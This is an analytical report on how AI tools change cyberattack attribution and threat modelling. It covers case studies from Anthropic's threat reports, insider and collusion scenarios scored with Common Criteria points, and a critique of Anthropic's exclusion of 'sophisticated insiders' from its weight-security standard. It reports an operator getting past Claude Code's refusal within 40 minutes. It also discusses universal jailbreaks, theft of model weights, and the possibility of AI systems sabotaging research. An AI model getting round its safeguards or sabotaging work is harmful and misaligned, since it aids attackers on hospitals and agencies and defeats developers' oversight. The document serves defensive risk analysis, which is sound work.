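In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, and that intent now separates states from criminals and activists better than ability does. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September. Anthropic had already written in August 2025 that traditional assumptions linking an attacker's sophistication to the complexity of the attack no longer held.

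The best example in the September report is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone, targeting 42 political parties, media organisations and related entities in Europe and breaking into at least 14. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and built a search engine to find people in the stolen data who were connected to a political movement. The attack on one victim's backups would have reinfected the systems when the victim restored them. An investigator who saw only this work might well have suspected an intelligence service.

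A second case involves two undergraduates in China, part of a group that targeted about fifty organisations. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. This case fits the claim about skill but is harder to reconcile with the claim about intent. The group studied foreign governments and collected military documents, which suggests espionage. Yet it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims in China, and one of the students was applying for a job in offensive security. The students could have been working for a state, practising for a career, or both.

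Anthropic still used technical habits to identify some attackers. It linked another operation to Russian espionage because the operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets were consistent with such work, and public reporting supported the link. The quality of an attack alone is now weaker evidence about the attacker. Language, choice of targets, shared infrastructure and careless mistakes can still help an investigator, although attackers can fake some of these.

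If AI helps more attackers carry out expert-looking intrusions, such intrusions become weaker evidence of a state's involvement, but they can still be evidence. Suppose states carry out 10% of intrusions, and half of their intrusions look expert, compared with 2% of everyone else's. An expert-looking intrusion then has about a 74% chance of coming from a state. If AI raises the 2% to 20% and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 22%. Investigators could no longer accuse a state on that basis, but they would still have more reason to suspect one than the initial 10% gave them.

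Nobody has published the real percentages, and we can't calculate them from the September report, because it presents what Anthropic calls its most notable and novel cases, which Anthropic says aren't typical misuse. A few cases of activists who operate like spies show that such people exist, but not how common they are. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) brought the claim to a wider audience, but it repeats the company's findings without testing them.

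Anthropic also has mixed incentives when it reports on its own product. Dramatic cases advertise how capable its models are, and successful bans advertise its safeguards. Outsiders could check little of the November 2025 report. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) describes a complaint that the report lacked the traces defenders would need to find the attack on their own networks. The September report does list internet addresses and other indicators for several of its cases, so other companies can look for the same attackers, but they can't see the conversations Anthropic used to judge how much the AI contributed.

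The firewall case suggests that apparent sophistication is more misleading in some kinds of evidence than in others. AWS writes that the number and variety of custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. The investigators avoided that mistaken conclusion because they could examine the tools, which were crude and broke easily, and read the notes about failed attacks. A victim who saw only the successful part of the campaign would have had much less evidence of the attacker's limits. Investigators should therefore look for what an attacker tried and couldn't do, since an AI may supply good commands without the judgement to recover when they fail.

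### The case that AI only refines existing abilities

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay by Jiwon Lim for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. Lim wrote it after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and before the September report. The essay argues that AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and it describes the gains for states such as Russia and China as "refinements to capabilities that the actors already possessed".

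Lim expects moderately resourced attackers to gain the most from AI, following an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that this is highly likely. These attackers know enough to check what an AI produces, but previously lacked the staff to attack many victims quickly. Less-skilled criminals often can't recognise an AI's mistakes. For example, two families of ransomware had the same encryption flaws because both came from templates produced by the same criminal AI tool.

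Lim's main example of a typical AI-assisted attack is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and quickly improve exploits. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got past this and was running live attacks within 40 minutes. The operator directed every stage, so Lim regards fully autonomous attacks as still largely aspirational.

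The cases in the September report weaken that last point. In one supply-chain theft by affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting access tokens from more than 40 organisations' cloud systems in about 34 hours. The previously unknown flaws that the Chinese students found also count against Lim's claim that AI isn't producing new exploits at scale, though Anthropic calls most of them only "possible".

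The two sources disagree about methods much less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic also writes that the attacks are familiar, that they rely on weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that people still choose the targets and decide how to make money. Some of the most serious compromises it describes came from operations that a person directed throughout.

Lim and Anthropic differ on how far down the skill range the gains extend. The firewall intruder's case supports Lim's view that well-defended victims are hard to attack and Anthropic's view that an unskilled person can now reach many victims. The extortionist and the Mexican case both fit Lim's account of mid-skilled attackers. Describing a state's gain as "refinement" can also hide a large increase in harm if the state uses the labour it saves to carry out more attacks.

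### Planning before an attack

The hacktivist complicates the work of an investigator trying to identify who carried out a particular attack, because a state could have done the same things. For a planner working out who could carry out the next attack, it matters most that a single activist can now do these things. A threat model that excludes activists because of their limited skill is probably out of date.

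Mishcon de Reya draws this conclusion from Anthropic's June study and advises organisations to revisit the assumption that unsophisticated attackers pose limited risk. The advice is sound, but the recorded cases support a more precise version. Planners have good reason to expect more attackers who look for any organisation with a basic weakness, but there is less evidence that an unskilled attacker can keep up an attack on one organisation that has dealt with those weaknesses.

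For the hospital, this means including low-skilled outsiders and checking whether any of its systems has a weakness that someone could find by scanning the whole internet. The firewall intruder would probably have moved on if the hospital had required a second check at login and kept its management pages off the internet. The hospital could rely less on these measures against the extortionist, who had knowledge as well as an agent, or against a state group that specifically wanted its records.

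Attribution affects planning indirectly. Estimates like SaferAI's start from statistics on past attacks, which are accurate only if investigators assigned those attacks to the right kind of group. If investigators keep treating expert work as a sign of a state, they will attribute some attacks by activists and gangs to states. Planners who rely on those figures will then underestimate the attackers AI has helped most. Records of new attacks should therefore list the evidence for the attacker's identity separately from the quality of the work, and leave the identity blank when quality is the only evidence.

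## Insiders of the attacked organisation, and collusion with outsiders

The extortionist, the firewall intruder and the state-sponsored group each had to break into a network before they could do anything there, while the hospital's billing clerk already has a login. Whether people like the clerk belong in the threat model for an AI intrusion tool depends on what the tool would add to the access they already have. The answer may differ for a careless nurse, a bribed technician and a spy hired under a false name. This section covers only insiders at the attacked organisation, because an employee of the AI developer who steals the model poses a separate problem.

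### Who counts as an insider

NIST's glossary defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, such as its buildings, information and systems. The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insider cases for more than two decades, uses a broader definition. It includes people who once had authorised access, and it explicitly covers both accidental and deliberate harm.

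| Case | Insider under NIST's definition | Insider under CERT's definition | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious employee acting alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negligent employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee whom outsiders recruit or bribe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider hired under a false identity | Yes, once hired | Yes, once hired | Yes, if working with people outside |
| Former employee whose login still works | No | Yes | No, unless someone helps |
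| Outsider using stolen credentials | No | No | No |

Both definitions cover negligent employees because employers want to prevent accidents as well as attacks. A threat model for misuse of an AI tool covers people who choose to attack, so it can leave negligent employees off its list of attackers. Their mistakes still matter because they can make an outsider's job easier, as when a nurse reuses a weak password, so an evaluator should build such mistakes into the test network.

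Someone hired under a false identity is harder to classify. It makes more sense to treat this person as an outsider while they are applying and as an insider once they start work than as an outsider throughout. From the first working day they have an account and perhaps a company laptop, and the defences that keep strangers out no longer apply. One could still argue that the impostor never had permission, because the employer gave it to a person who doesn't exist.

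Whether using someone else's password involves collusion depends on whether its owner agreed. A hospital clerk who enters a password on a fake login page has not colluded with the outsider who then uses it, but a clerk who sells the password is an insider colluding with the buyer. The hospital's login records may look the same in both cases. A second check at login, such as a code sent to the clerk's phone, can stop a thief who has only the password, but it won't stop a buyer if the clerk is willing to pass on the code.

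Former employees show why authorised access and working access need separate entries. A dismissed worker loses permission immediately, but their login may keep working for hours or months if nobody cancels it. Under NIST's definition this person is an outsider, even though they know the systems and can still log in. The simplest solution is to name former employees in the threat model and record whether their logins still work.

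### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a contractor that provided software and services to more than 45 US federal agencies. CyberScoop identifies the company as Opexus. The company fired both brothers. The US Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (December 2025) alleges that Muneeb then deleted about 96 databases of government information on or about 18 February 2025. Many held records of freedom of information requests, and some held sensitive investigative files.

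About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Prosecutors say he also asked about clearing the logs of a second kind of system, according to CyberScoop.

Both brothers have been convicted. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a page for possible victims, records that Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. The Record's *Virginia man found guilty of deleting 96 government databases* reports that a jury found Sohaib guilty of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The Justice Department scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September 2026, with a maximum of 21 years. The victims' page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December but doesn't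 identify which brother it is for. None of these offences depends on the AI queries, so the convictions don't prove the account of those queries.

Even if the allegation is true, it is weak evidence that AI makes insiders more dangerous. The brothers deleted databases before the first reported query, so the tool could at most have helped them hide the deletions, and a search engine might have worked as well. They weren't beginners either, as both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation.

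At least one way into the systems evidently still worked after the company fired the brothers. Under CERT's definition they were insiders throughout, but under NIST's they had become outsiders by the time the databases disappeared. An analyst who excluded insiders and tested only outsiders who start without access would have missed the brothers.

Sohaib's password offence is a better example of misuse by someone still employed. According to The Record, prosecutors claim that he gave his brother the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint with a federal agency, and that someone then opened that person's email without permission. This is also collusion between two insiders, with no outsider involved.

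### North Korean workers and a bribed technician

North Korea has placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the government. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described operators who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work. Some of them apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send.

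The report describes accounts that Anthropic found on its own service and doesn't identify defendants, so readers can't check it against a court outcome. Courts have convicted people who helped similar workers. In July 2025, a US judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison after she pleaded guilty to a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers would seem to be in the United States. Her conviction confirms the method of infiltration but doesn't show that the workers used AI.

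These cases show that although an AI tool can't supply authorised access directly, it can help someone win a job that comes with it. The same person may then use a different AI tool to go further than the job allows. Most of these workers seem to want a salary, although the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money. A threat model limited to attacks would leave out the months in which such a worker quietly does the job.

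In July 2025, São Paulo police arrested a technician at C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to the payment systems of Brazil's central bank. According to the police, he admitted selling his login to thieves and running commands they sent him, for a total of about 15,000 reais, or less than $3,000. The thieves took hundreds of millions of reais from accounts that banks held for settling payments. The details remain allegations because they rest on an arrest and a reported confession, not a conviction.

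The technician in the theft reportedly said that he already had access and that the outsiders gave him instructions. A capable AI agent could give similar instructions to a technician with no criminal contacts. None of these three cases shows an unskilled employee using AI this way, so the possibility is still an inference from what the tools can do.

### Four reasons to leave insiders out

Insiders need less skill than outsiders, so a tool that supplies skill might help them less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study led by SaferAI, gives this argument some indirect support. Its estimates suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting in, running hostile code and causing the final damage. An employee who already has a login may gain nothing from help with getting in.

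Whether this argument holds depends on what the insider wants to do. If the clerk wants to copy the billing records that are open on the screen, the tool adds almost nothing. If the clerk wants to copy the whole patient database or shut down the hospital's backups, the clerk's permissions cover little of the task and the rest takes hacking skill. The argument is therefore a good reason to exclude misuse that stays within a person's permissions, but not to exclude employees who use the tool to get beyond them.

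A second argument is that employers already have controls for insiders, including background checks, limits on access and monitoring. The Akhter case shows how these can fail. The Record reports that the company fired the brothers after learning of their earlier felony convictions, so it found out only once they were working there. Firing them created a new danger, because someone still had to close every route into the systems. The case shows that having such controls isn't enough reason to leave insiders out of a threat model, though one case can't show how often the controls fail.

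The developer of an AI tool is also in a poor position to make this argument. A hospital knows whom it has hired and what they can access, but a developer releasing a tool to the public would be making a claim about the controls at every organisation that someone might attack, most of which it has never examined. The developer may be able to spot suspicious requests on a service it runs, but, as Zhang points out, it can no longer monitor or withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Any remaining protection against a malicious employee would then have to come from the employer or investigators.

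The shortage of data is a more serious obstacle. To estimate yearly damage, an analyst would need to know how many employees would attack their employer if they had the skill. That number is hard to get from records of past cases, because they include few people who wanted to attack but didn't know how. Employers may also deal with incidents privately. Estimates of insider harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

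But much of the question about uplift can be answered without those records. An evaluator can build a copy of an office network, give volunteers an ordinary employee's login, and ask half of them to reach a protected database with the AI tool and half without it. This would measure how much the tool helps in one attempt. The evaluator could leave out an estimate of how many employees would be willing to make such an attempt until there is better evidence.

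Finally, a narrow scope makes estimates clearer. SaferAI's ransomware gang starts with no access, so its analysts can work through the same sequence of steps for every attempt. Adding employees with many different permissions would make the average hard to interpret. This is a reason to calculate results for insiders separately, and perhaps later, but it isn't evidence of whether those results would be large or small.

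A developer could reasonably publish the outsider estimate first, but should state that it covers only attackers who start without a login, so that nobody mistakes it for an estimate of all misuse.

### Access and skill as complements

The main argument for including insiders is that access and skill are each more useful to an attacker who also has the other. A login to the billing system is of limited use to someone who can't get from there to the patient database, and knowing how to do that is of limited use to someone who can't enter the network.

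Suppose, for example, that an unskilled outsider has a 10% chance of getting into the network and, once inside, a 2% chance of reaching the database. Multiplying the two gives the outsider a 0.2% chance of success. The clerk is already inside, so the clerk's chance is 2%.

Now suppose that an AI tool raises the chance of completing the second stage from 2% to 30%, without helping anyone get in. The outsider's overall chance rises to 3% and the clerk's to 30%. Both become 15 times as likely to succeed, but the clerk gains 28 percentage points and the outsider less than three.

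If the tool also helps with entry and raises the outsider's chance of getting in to 50%, the outsider's overall chance becomes 15%. That is 75 times as high as before, a much larger relative gain than the clerk's, though still a smaller absolute one. If an agent could get through every hospital's defences, the clerk's login would give almost no advantage. The complement argument therefore works best for tools that are better at moving around inside networks than at getting into them, and it also works for victims with strong outer defences.

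The number of insiders capable of an attack also matters. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 employees, ten of whom know enough about hacking to get beyond their permissions. In any year, one employee in 5,000 is angry or desperate enough to try, and skill and willingness are unrelated. Without AI, the hospital should expect a willing employee with the necessary skill about once in 500 years. If an AI tool gave every employee that skill, the hospital should expect one every year.

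These numbers are invented, and the second is an extreme case because no tool works for everyone. They show why a low rate of malice can still matter when a tool removes the need for a rare skill. The same reasoning applies to outsiders, but they must also find a way in, which every employee in the example already has.

Outsiders can also gain access by paying an employee. If the police account of the Brazilian case is right, the payment was well within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation. Skilled outsiders already buy stolen passwords and rent servers, so it would be strange to include them in a threat model but assume they would never bribe an employee.

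### Testing the argument with attack potential points

Security laboratories can put some of these factors on one scale using *CEM:2022* (2022), Common Criteria's methodology for evaluating the security of IT products. It scores the effort an attack requires by adding points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment. A total of 0 to 9 requires an attacker with "Basic" potential, 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High".

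Suppose an attack needs an expert, two months and sensitive knowledge of how a product works. It also needs only standard equipment and a moderate window of opportunity, which means access for less than a month. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI tool lets a layman carry it out in a week, and that an insider already has the knowledge and unlimited access, so those factors add no difficulty for the insider.

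| Factor | Outsider | Outsider with AI | Insider | Insider with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Potential required | High | Enhanced-Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

The tool takes 12 points off the attack for both the insider and the outsider. The reductions are equal because the points are added, which makes a gain in expertise worth the same whatever access the attacker has. If access and skill are complements, the value of that gain depends on access, so the table can't prove that they are complements.

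For a fairly capable attacker, who can manage attacks rated up to 13 points on this scale, either the AI tool or an insider's position would be enough to bring this attack within reach. A weaker attacker, limited to 9 points, the top of the Basic range, would need both. The billing clerk is much closer to the weaker attacker.

A single point can change the category, so the assumptions need testing. The next table changes them one at a time.

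| Changed assumption | Outsider | Outsider with AI | Insider | Insider with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Insider needs a brief window of access | 24 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Insider lacks the sensitive knowledge | 24 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| AI tool counts as bespoke equipment | 24 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Tool still needs a proficient user and a month | 24 | 18 | 13 | 7 |

The second row accounts for the possibility that employers monitor their staff. Common Criteria assigns zero points for access only if the attacker faces no risk of detection during it, and most employees face some risk. Rating the insider's window of opportunity as "easy" adds one point and moves the insider without AI from Enhanced-Basic to Moderate.

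The third row fits the clerk better, since the clerk can open billing records but doesn't know how the hospital arranged its network. In Common Criteria, "sensitive" refers to knowledge restricted to particular teams inside the product's developer. Adapted to a hospital's network, the term would cover what a network administrator knows and most of the staff don't. A hospital with thousands of employees may have only a handful who score as low as the first row suggests.

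The fourth row concerns how freely people can get the tool. Common Criteria gives no points for equipment that anyone can download, but seven for very sophisticated software or equipment with controlled distribution. A restricted intrusion agent arguably belongs in the second category. If so, publishing it would make the attack seven points easier for everyone who couldn't get it before. The methodology describes a similar effect with older tools, in which attackers need little expertise because skilled people have created easy-to-use attack tools and distributed them freely.

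In every row, the insider with AI stays within the Basic range and the outsider with AI remains above it. Combining two unfavourable assumptions can reverse this. An attack by a clerk who lacked the sensitive knowledge and also had to obtain a restricted tool would score 15 points, more than the attack by the outsider with AI in the original example.

All these totals are approximate. Common Criteria warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and that its factors are often not independent. For instance, expertise can replace time, so a tool that reduces the need for both may be credited twice for what is partly the same gain. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, compares these points with a separate table for smartcards, which uses different values and scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. This distinction matters for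 AI tools because one person may use an agent to find a flaw that thousands of others then exploit.

Anyone who reuses the method should also check the current edition, because ISO (2026) published a new version of the corresponding international standard in May 2026.

The score also doesn't measure whether anyone would attempt the attack. Common Criteria treats motivation separately and describes it as difficult to turn into a probability except at the extremes. An attack that scores one point for an employee may still be very rare if almost every employee is honest or afraid of prison.

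### What collusion adds

The next table returns to the original attack and uses the same points to show what an outsider gains by paying an insider for information, access or both.

| What the insider supplies | Outsider without AI | Outsider with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24, High | 12, Enhanced-Basic |
| Sensitive knowledge | 17, Moderate | 5, Basic |
| Unlimited access | 20, High | 8, Basic |
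| Both | 13, Enhanced-Basic | 1, Basic |

Without AI, an outsider whom an insider had only let in would still need High attack potential. With AI, the attack falls into the Basic range if the insider either lets the outsider in or describes the network. An employee could therefore give enough help in conversation, without touching a computer. A threat model that looks for collusion only where an employee hands over a password may miss this help.

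The comparison rests on the same assumption about adding points, and on the insider's help being free and reliable. Accomplices want money, lose their nerve and sometimes talk to the police. Recruiting one also creates evidence, such as messages and payments, that investigators can find. The outsider has to weigh the expense and risks against the easier attack.

AI could make collusion more or less common. A capable AI agent gives a gang less reason to bribe an employee, because the gang may be able to get in without inside help. It also gives a malicious employee less reason to find a gang, because the agent can supply the expertise. But tools that write fluently in any language could help gangs approach many more employees, and people who previously couldn't use purchased logins might start buying them. We have no data on which effect is stronger.

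If employees stop needing accomplices, some defences will work less well. A hospital might watch for staff in contact with criminals, or rely on police who monitor forums where criminals recruit. Neither would detect a clerk working alone with an AI agent on a home computer, so the hospital would have to notice unusual activity on its own network. A misuse analysis that includes only bribed employees would leave out the kind of insider that AI tools may make more common.

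RAND's OC3 level groups insiders with crime syndicates, so an analyst who models collusion should profile the employee and the gang separately, then state what they exchange. If the employee only sells a password, the gang gets only the access that password gives. If the employee stays involved, they can also use the employee's knowledge, answer security checks and react when something goes wrong.

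The present evidence gives good reason to include employees who use an AI tool to get beyond their permissions, along with outsiders who pay for their help. Recorded cases show that people misuse their positions, that outsiders pay for access and that AI can help an impostor get hired. They don't yet show an ordinary employee using an agent to become a capable intruder, but the trial with volunteers and an office login would be an inexpensive way to test whether one could. An analyst can leave out employees who copy files they already have access to, since the tool adds so little to that.

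## Insiders at the AI developer and among approved users

A hospital employee who misuses an AI intrusion tool mainly harms the hospital. An employee of the tool's developer who copied and published the model weights would change what outsiders at every skill level could do to every hospital. Approved users are organisations whose staff may use capabilities withheld from the public. An employee of one could cause a smaller version of the same problem by sharing a login. An analyst who estimates uplift with safeguards switched on assumes that no insider at the developer or an approved user gives outsiders the weights or a login.

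| What gets out | What a new user needs | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Computers that can run a large model, or someone who rents out a copy | None that the user can't remove | No |
| A login or API key (a code that lets software use the model) | Very little | Those on the account, such as monitoring | Yes, once it notices |
| An approved user's results, such as a working exploit | Enough skill to use them | None | No, but the software's maker can repair the flaw |

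Stolen weights would at first help only attackers who can afford the computers that a large model needs. Amateurs could use the model once a criminal with servers started renting out a copy. A leaked access key helps an amateur immediately, but only until the developer cancels it.

How much a leak helps attackers also depends on which models they can already get. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the opinion that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, is about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If so, a leak of Mythos 5 now would help attackers little. A leak soon after a developer finishes a new model would help them more, because downloadable models need time to catch up.

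According to the same commentary, Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. The public version has broader classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests. The restriction therefore depends entirely on those classifiers and on whom Anthropic invites. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

### Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders"

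Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard sets requirements for protecting model weights from theft, mainly by attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic clarified which attackers the standard covers in version 2.0, of October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect in March 2025, records no later change to those attackers. It lists hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "internal employees" and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

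A footnote to the term "internal employees" promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Most readers would take that exception to mean a few well-trained spies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, kept "internal employees" in the list and rewrote the footnote. The standard now excludes all state-compromised and "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. "Basic" insiders, who have neither kind of access, remain in scope.

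This definition uses "sophisticated" to describe only access, although the word usually describes skill, as it does in STIX. A researcher who knows nothing about hacking but can request access to the weights therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, while a former intelligence-service hacker who now works in sales counts as a basic one. RAND's OC3 has a similar problem because it also treats access as a substitute for skill.

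The two definitions also overlap. An employee who could request access but hasn't counts as a basic insider, because they have no access, and as a sophisticated one, because they can ask for it. Anthropic presumably means to classify that person as sophisticated, but whether they are in scope depends on the classification.

An intrusion agent makes the boundary harder to maintain. The ex-hacker in sales, or a colleague with no hacking background, could use an agent to get beyond their permissions and reach the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's threat model for ASL-3 includes attackers who start with limited access and extend it. But to find out whether the standard still stops basic insiders, an evaluator has to test it against insiders using the best agent available to them at work, which may be more capable than the one sold to customers.

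The definition may also cover people who have never worked for Anthropic. Read literally, it includes anyone with the relevant access, even staff at cloud companies whose machines run the models, although the phrase "internal employees" suggests otherwise. In its ASL-3 activation report, Anthropic requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, but doesn't specify whether those protections must work against staff who can reach the weights.

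### Whether the reasons apply to intrusion tools

Anthropic's activation report lists sophisticated and state-compromised insiders as out of scope and refers readers to the policy for the distinction. The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons for two dangers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic is mainly concerned that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It adds that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't change the risk much. For AI that automates research, it mainly worries about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

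The small number of employees makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage from one. Suppose a jailbreak once a year gives 1,000 people unrestricted use of a model for a month before the developer fixes it, which is about 83 person-years of use. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year that an employee steals the weights and publishes them, and that 50,000 people would then use the model for a year before something better replaced it. The expected use from theft is 1,000 person-years, or twelve times as much. If the thief instead sold the weights to a gang of 50 who kept them secret, the expected use would be one person-year.

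These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may have good reason to think that theft followed by publication is far less likely than 2%. But to support its argument, Anthropic needs to estimate what thieves would do with the weights, as well as count the possible thieves.

Neither reason was about cyberattacks. Version 2.2 lists them as a capability that Anthropic would keep investigating and sets no threshold for stronger protection. The biological argument also applies poorly to cyberattacks. Anthropic believes that most of the help an AI could give with biological weapons would require repeated interactions over a long period, so brief access is of limited use. Anthropic's own engineers reported working exploits after one night, which suggests that an intrusion agent can be useful much faster, so even an insider who could share access for only a weekend might matter.

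Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it claims to be able to stop, but it does try to make theft harder for them. Under its two-party system, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anyone who goes through this process is, by definition, a sophisticated insider. Two colluding employees would weaken the approval step considerably. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes copying such large files slower and easier to notice.

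### The timing of the amendment

The amendment took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025. The obvious criticism is that a company shouldn't narrow a standard just before it first has to meet it. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or found it couldn't meet the old wording.

On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision". In the changelog, the company responds to the substantive criticism by arguing that the dangers in question don't warrant protection against these insiders, but it doesn't discuss the timing. In its favour, Anthropic published and explained the change. It also hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and applied the standard as a precaution. The old promise to mitigate "most insider risk" was vague enough that outsiders could hardly have checked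 it, and the new definition is at least more specific.

Calling the change "minor" still seems wrong, because it widened the standard's exclusion from a rare kind of spy to everyone who could most easily steal the weights. The October 2024 plans on the same page had included simulated insider attacks and a programme against insider threats, so readers had some reason to expect the standard to cover insiders.

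### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its entire scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Both parts mention insiders at the threshold where AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

The recommendation is that, at that point, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, can't get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The developer must also consider internal tools that have fewer restrictions than its products, and the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission. Unlike the 2025 standard, which dealt with theft, this recommendation also covers employees who misuse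 a model without stealing it.

Anthropic's plan at this threshold is narrower. The company intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It says it can't commit to the full recommendation alone because rivals with weaker protections might overtake it, but it promises to meet similar standards in certain circumstances, such as if it has a clear lead.

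The policy's four categories of risk are two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses essentially the same four. Because none of them covers skill at intrusion, a model that was excellent at breaking into networks but unremarkable otherwise would not trigger the recommendation on insiders.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of previously unknown flaws are still outside the scope of its security for model weights. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't reliably stop either group and believes that no other leading developer can.

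Anthropic gave a different reason in 2025, when it argued that the models weren't dangerous enough to justify protection against these insiders. It now emphasizes what any developer can achieve. Both reasons could be true, but only the first would make the remaining risk acceptable.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. As it closes other ways to get unrestricted use of its models, for example by checking customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. By the same logic, criminals and states would have more reason to bribe or recruit an employee.

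### RAND's security levels, Google and the law

A system at each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, can probably stop operations at the matching OC level. SL2 therefore doesn't cover insiders, despite RAND's warning about them, while SL3 covers those with significant access.

| Text | Insiders it covers | Insiders it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | None | All |
| RAND, SL3 | Insiders with significant access | Those who take part in operations above OC3 |
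| Anthropic, March 2025 | Most employees | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Employees who can't get access to systems that process the weights | Anyone who can, and anyone a state has compromised |
| Anthropic, July 2026, recommendation for the industry | All, up to the chief executive, once AI can automate research | Doesn't apply to a model that is only good at intrusion |

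A developer that meets Anthropic's ASL-3 has not shown that it meets RAND's SL3, despite the shared number. The two standards mostly agree about outsiders, since both cover organised criminals, terrorists and industrial spies. But SL3 also covers insiders with significant access, who are close to those Anthropic excludes from ASL-3 as sophisticated. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic refers to RAND's scale and suggests that the most dangerous capabilities would probably require security roughly equal to SL4.

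Google recommends a level of security for a model that would greatly assist cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't exclude insiders with access from the attackers this security is meant to stop. It leaves misuse by its own staff to baseline controls.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit than either company. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those whose models pose systemic risk must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including "insider threats". But that term is broad, and a developer could argue that covering employees with little access satisfies the requirement.

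California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they approach certain risks, including their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a developer might well comply even if it disclosed that senior engineers could steal the weights. The requirement covers only unreleased weights, so it doesn't apply to an approved user who shares a login.

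### What vetting can and can't check

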